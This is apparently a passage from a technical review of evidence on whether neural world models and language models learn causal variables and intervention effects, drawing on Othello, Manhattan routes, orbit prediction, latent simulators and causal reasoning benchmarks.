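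These experiments address the variables requirement by showing that a model can build a useful variable, the state of the board, from data that do not include it. The edit is an intervention on the network, so it shows what causes the network's output, not whether the network represents causes in the world. Othello also avoids the main difficulty of the course example, because the list of moves completely determines the board and no hidden trait can affect both a move and its result.

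*MetaOthello* (2026) trained models on games with different versions of the rules. Edits based on a probe for one version worked nearly as well on games under another, even when the two probes were only moderately similar. This would make sense if the model stored the board in one format and applied different rules to it, much as a causal model keeps its variables when a mechanism changes. But the models had seen games under both sets of rules, so the test doesn't show that they could handle rules they hadn't seen. The edits also covered all eight layers, which the paper acknowledges may be excessive.

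Training can make a model rely more on its internal representation. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) studies models that solve a Rubik's cube. Researchers replaced a model's representation of one cube state with that of another state that was equally far from solved but had different good moves. Models that had explicitly learned to model the cube, either before or while learning to solve it, more often chose a good move for the substituted state.

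Planning is more demanding because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore sets a stricter standard, under which a single edit must lead to the intended series of later states and produce different results from random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target.

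### Streets that don't fit together

Another approach is to check whether a model's behaviour fits one consistent world, without examining its internal activity. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Keyon Vafa and others, 2024) applied this test to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on routes through Manhattan written as series of turns. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some noise, and a third from random walks. The maps reconstructed from their outputs looked little like Manhattan.

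They then forced detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with another legal one. All the models navigated well without detours and got worse as detours became more common. The model trained on random walks performed best with detours. The positivity condition would lead us to expect this, since shortest routes contain little information about what to do after a wrong turn.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) challenges the conclusion that such a model has an incoherent map. It found a highly accurate internal map of Manhattan in the model trained on random walks, and edits confirmed that the model used this map to navigate. The model's routes were still unreliable. A bad map can cause bad routes, but so can failing to keep track of position or to choose the next turn correctly.

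The reply covers only the model that already handled detours best, so the other two may still have bad maps. But it shows that behaviour alone can understate what a model has learned. An agent with this problem would have roughly the right transition function but apply it to the wrong state, so the interventional rule would give the wrong answer.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can also predict one thing almost perfectly without learning a law that would apply to anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by training a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planetary positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

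They then trained the model further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when the predictions came from a comparison method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

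This comparison seems somewhat unfair, because the comparison method received the planets' masses and the transformer didn't. Nobody can calculate the force on a planet from its path without knowing its mass, since a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around the same sun. The heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is also harder to move. But a transformer that had learned the inverse-square law should still have predicted weaker forces at greater distances, so the missing masses can't explain the whole failure.

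Vafa and colleagues also applied a more general test to Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained models on a few labelled games. A model that generalises by board should give the same label to two games that reach the same board through different moves, and it should usually be able to give different labels to different boards. After pretraining on Othello, a transformer's score for treating identical boards alike stayed at about 0.70, where 1 is perfect, while its score for distinguishing different boards fell from 0.84 to 0.62. In four other types of network, pretraining raised the first score and lowered the second.

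The models seemed to group boards that allow the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a model to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. This fits the earlier finding that Othello-GPT uses a board representation to predict moves. A model trained to predict legal moves is rewarded only for distinguishing boards in ways that affect those moves, and a new task, such as working out which colour has more pieces, may need other distinctions. Models with better scores on the general test also did better on new tasks of this kind.

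### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the transformer failed to learn gravity because of how Vafa and colleagues built it. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. In the paper's simpler test, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally accurate learned map.

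They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The model then predicted orbits well, but what it represented depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

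The result with two positions is not very surprising. For small time steps, the laws of motion give

next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + (time step)² · acceleration

so a model that sees only two positions can hardly predict the next one without calculating something close to the acceleration. All the simulated suns also had the same strength of gravity, which removed the problem of unknown masses. Limiting the model to two positions gave it a hint that a researcher studying an unknown system might not have. The evidence also comes from probes without edits.

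The difference between fitting ellipses and calculating forces would matter after an intervention. Suppose a rocket pushes a planet onto a new orbit. An ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions would mostly describe the old orbit, while a model that calculated forces could adjust after two new observations. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models would handle unfamiliar situations better. On ordinary orbits, the models that saw more positions predicted more accurately, so choosing a model by its prediction error would favour those that fit ellipses.

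### Learned simulators and the effects of actions

The most direct test for planning is to take an action in the real environment and in the model, then compare the effects. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, did this with models that compress images into a list of numbers and predict how those numbers change when an agent acts. The test has three steps:

1. Check that a probe can read the relevant variable from the model's representation of the current state.
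2. Take two different actions from the same starting point in the real environment, and check that the probe can detect the difference between the end states.
3. Let the model imagine the results of the same actions, and compare the imagined difference with the real one.

If either of the first two steps fails, the third can't be interpreted, because the fault may lie in the probe.

In one environment, a simulated cheetah runs and the relevant variable is the speed of its body after five time steps. Three versions of a model called LeWorldModel, which learns from video without being told the task, passed the first two steps. Their imagined effects were much worse than a prediction that the actions would make no difference:

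| Environment and model | Current state (R²) | Real effect (R²) | Imagined effect (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Spinning a finger-operated hinge, LeWorldModel | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

The actions changed the models' overall representation in roughly the right direction, but the part that carried information about speed changed in an unrelated direction and by about twice as much as it should have. PreJEPA, a different type of model, instead predicted almost no effect. For every model in the table, the probe did worse on the predicted end state than on the real one, though the gap varied a lot, even between copies of the same model on the same task.

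The cheetah measurements are weak, since the probe explained at most 20% of the variation in LeWorldModel's real effects. But the experimenter chose the actions, so a hidden common cause cannot have produced the errors. These models failed to predict the effects of an agent's own actions, even though they contained information about the variable the actions changed.

Standard measures of quality did not reveal such problems. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, a model that learns to predict rewards as well as states, and found that its reward predictions had small errors at every size. The largest version had nearly the best reward predictions but the worst predictions of how the simulated cheetah would move, and its performance collapsed when it planned. Across the five sizes, models with larger errors about movement tended to earn lower rewards (a rank correlation of −0.90). This result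 is only suggestive, because the five models are related and were tested on one task.

Disagreement between copies of a model is also an unreliable warning of prediction error. For five copies of PreJEPA, its rank correlation with prediction error was 0.68 when the actions resembled those of a trained agent, but 0.03 when the actions were random. A planner that considers unusual actions would therefore get little warning when it most needs one. The environment had no hidden confounding, so ensembles can miss ordinary prediction errors as well as the confounding discussed earlier.

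Video generators show a similar weakness outside their training data. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained such models on simulated balls that moved and collided. The generated videos followed the laws of motion under conditions like those in training, but not at speeds or sizes outside that range. Larger models did not solve the problem. The models seemed to imitate the most similar training examples. Newer models may do better, but realistic images alone would not be enough evidence of this, because a plausible video can still show the wrong effect of an intervention.

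### Causal questions for language models

Language models can answer causal questions in words, which makes them easy to test but hard to interpret. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of variables from a benchmark, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time using only the variables' names, 13 percentage points better than earlier methods that analysed data. However, the researchers found that it could reproduce parts of the benchmark from memory.

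Matej Zečević and colleagues argued the same year that such models are "causal parrots". Text contains many statements about causes, and a model can learn to reproduce them as it learns any other pattern of words. It can therefore output the correct statement that altitude affects temperature without being able to work out the causes of something nobody has written about. On this account, correct answers reflect the training text and are not evidence that the model can infer causes from data.

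A remembered fact may be enough for a decision. If a language model was trained on text about a randomised trial of the course and correctly reproduces the finding that it raised employment by 0.4, the decision-maker can use this number in the interventional rule. The charge that a model only repeats its training text matters when the course is new, or when most writing about it repeats the naive correlation. Such a model would then present the 0.8 and 0.4 from the records as if they were effects.

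Tests that prevent simple recall gave much lower scores. Zhijing Jin and colleagues (2023) used letters to name sets of variables, listed their correlations and conditional independences, and asked which causal claims followed. This task is a verbal version of the Markov equivalence problem. Seventeen language models did little better than chance. Further training on such problems helped, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers changed the wording or the letters.

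Another benchmark from the same group tests probabilities. Each question gives a causal graph and some numbers, and the answer is calculated much as in the course example. Some questions describe situations that contradict common sense, so a model can't rely on facts from its training data. GPT-4 answered about 70% of the questions correctly when the prompt led it through the steps. In 2024 Haoang Chi and colleagues tested models on questions based on news articles that were probably not in the models' training data. The models scored much lower than on older questions.

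All of these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Correct answers from newer models are still hard to interpret, because their training data may include the published benchmarks. Tests built on new causal systems with invented variables avoid that problem, and tests where the model must collect its own data are even harder to answer from memory.

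### Choosing experiments and then acting

Psychologists developed one such test for children. A machine lights up when someone puts the right objects, called blickets, on it. The participant chooses which objects to try and then says which are blickets. In the easier version, a single blicket turns on the machine. The harder version takes two together, so the machine never lights up if the participant tests objects one at a time.

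Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave this test to language models in 2025. The models usually succeeded when one blicket was enough, but often failed when the machine needed two, even when the evidence for both rules was equally strong. This bias appeared in models of different families and sizes, and adults have a similar one. Having the models list possible rules and eliminate those that didn't fit the evidence reduced the bias. The bias matters for learning causal structure because an agent that never considers a kind of rule may not choose the experiment that would reveal it.

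An agent can also be designed around a causal graph that it fills in through experiments. Zhao and colleagues' agent predicted unfamiliar states more accurately than competing methods and received more reward when it used its model to act. In a simulated chemistry task with two noisy variables, its average reward was 13.8, compared with 11.2 for the best competing method and about 7 for two ordinary networks that did not learn a causal graph. Its lead over the best competing method was smaller than the variation between runs. In a task with a robot arm, its reward was 3.2, compared with 2.1 and 2.2 for the two ordinary networks.

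The advantage came partly from the experiments and probably partly from the graph. On a related chemistry task, the agent's prediction accuracy was 63% with its intervention checks and 48% without them, while the two ordinary networks reached 31% and 36%. Unlike most agents, it could set variables to any value, such as making a door open, without finding an action that would do so.

### Whether built-in causal structure helps

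A causal graph could help a model for several reasons. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) therefore proposes a fair comparison in which models with and without built-in causal structure get the same computing power and are tested on interventions outside the training range. If the models without it do equally well, the case for built-in structure is overstated.

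Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, added a causal component to eight existing models. The component sorts a model's internal representation into variables and learns a causal graph that connects them. The researchers changed part of a simulated scene, such as an object's position, and let the simulator calculate what happened next. The models had to pick the correct result from a set of candidates. Averaging the published scores for the eight models gives:

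| Environment | Correct without the component | Correct with the component | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bodies under gravity | 12.4% | 23.7% | 7 of 8 |
| Simulated chemistry | 25.0% | 28.3% | 5 of 8 |
| Flat shapes | 45.3% | 48.2% | 4 of 8 |
| Cubes | 25.8% | 26.9% | 5 of 8 |

Ding and colleagues emphasise the gravity task, where they report an average improvement of 102.5% and a rise from 11% to 41% for one model. Gains elsewhere were small, and 10 of the 32 scores fell. Predictions without any intervention sometimes became much worse. One chemistry model's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 16% on single-step predictions, and another's fell from 78% to 25% over ten steps.

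The causal graph also seems to account for only part of the improvement. To add it, the researchers trained the models in three stages, with practice at predicting several steps ahead. In a separate test on the gravity task, the original model chose correctly 11.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the model with the new training but no causal graph and 31% for the model with both. About four-fifths of the gain therefore came without the graph. The full version chose the correct answer first more often than the original model did but ranked it lower in other cases, so its average ranking of the correct answer was slightly worse.

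When simulator data were available, training also aligned the model's internal variables with the true values of variables such as position and velocity. That information would be valuable with or without a graph. It directly helps meet the variables requirement, which a model trained only on images has to meet without it. The tests therefore can't show whether such a component would discover useful variables in an environment nobody had already described.

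The demonstrations with random actions that Ghosh collected allow a more direct comparison. Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate causal graphs also made better predictions when the other agents behaved in unfamiliar ways (a rank correlation of 0.62). However, randomness in the demonstrations had improved both the graphs and the predictions, and the correlation disappeared among models trained with the same amount of randomness. The correlation therefore does not show that accurate graphs cause better predictions.

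The graph did help when information was missing. In a stretched version of one environment that the agents could only partly see, the error of Ghosh's model was 0.53 times that of a model without a graph. A wrong graph was worse than none, and when Ghosh deliberately corrupted the graphs, errors rose in every group of environments, by a median factor of 1.2 to 18, depending on the group. A built-in graph is thus useful mainly when the data are good enough to infer it correctly or when someone already knows it.

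Trying random actions in a familiar layout did not teach the models how to predict in a layout with a different shape. Ghosh moved trained models to rearranged layouts and compared their errors with those on the original layout. With almost no randomness in training, the errors were typically 1.9 times as large, and with almost complete randomness they were 5.3 times as large, whether or not the model had a graph. The models trained with almost complete randomness had smaller errors on the original layout, so their absolute errors on the rearranged layouts were not necessarily larger.

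Changing only the movement rule left the models' errors almost the same. A model can't learn a new rule without further training, so the change probably affected few test steps. The result doesn't show that the models could handle a change to a mechanism that affected more steps, which is the kind of distribution shift for which an agent would need a causal model.
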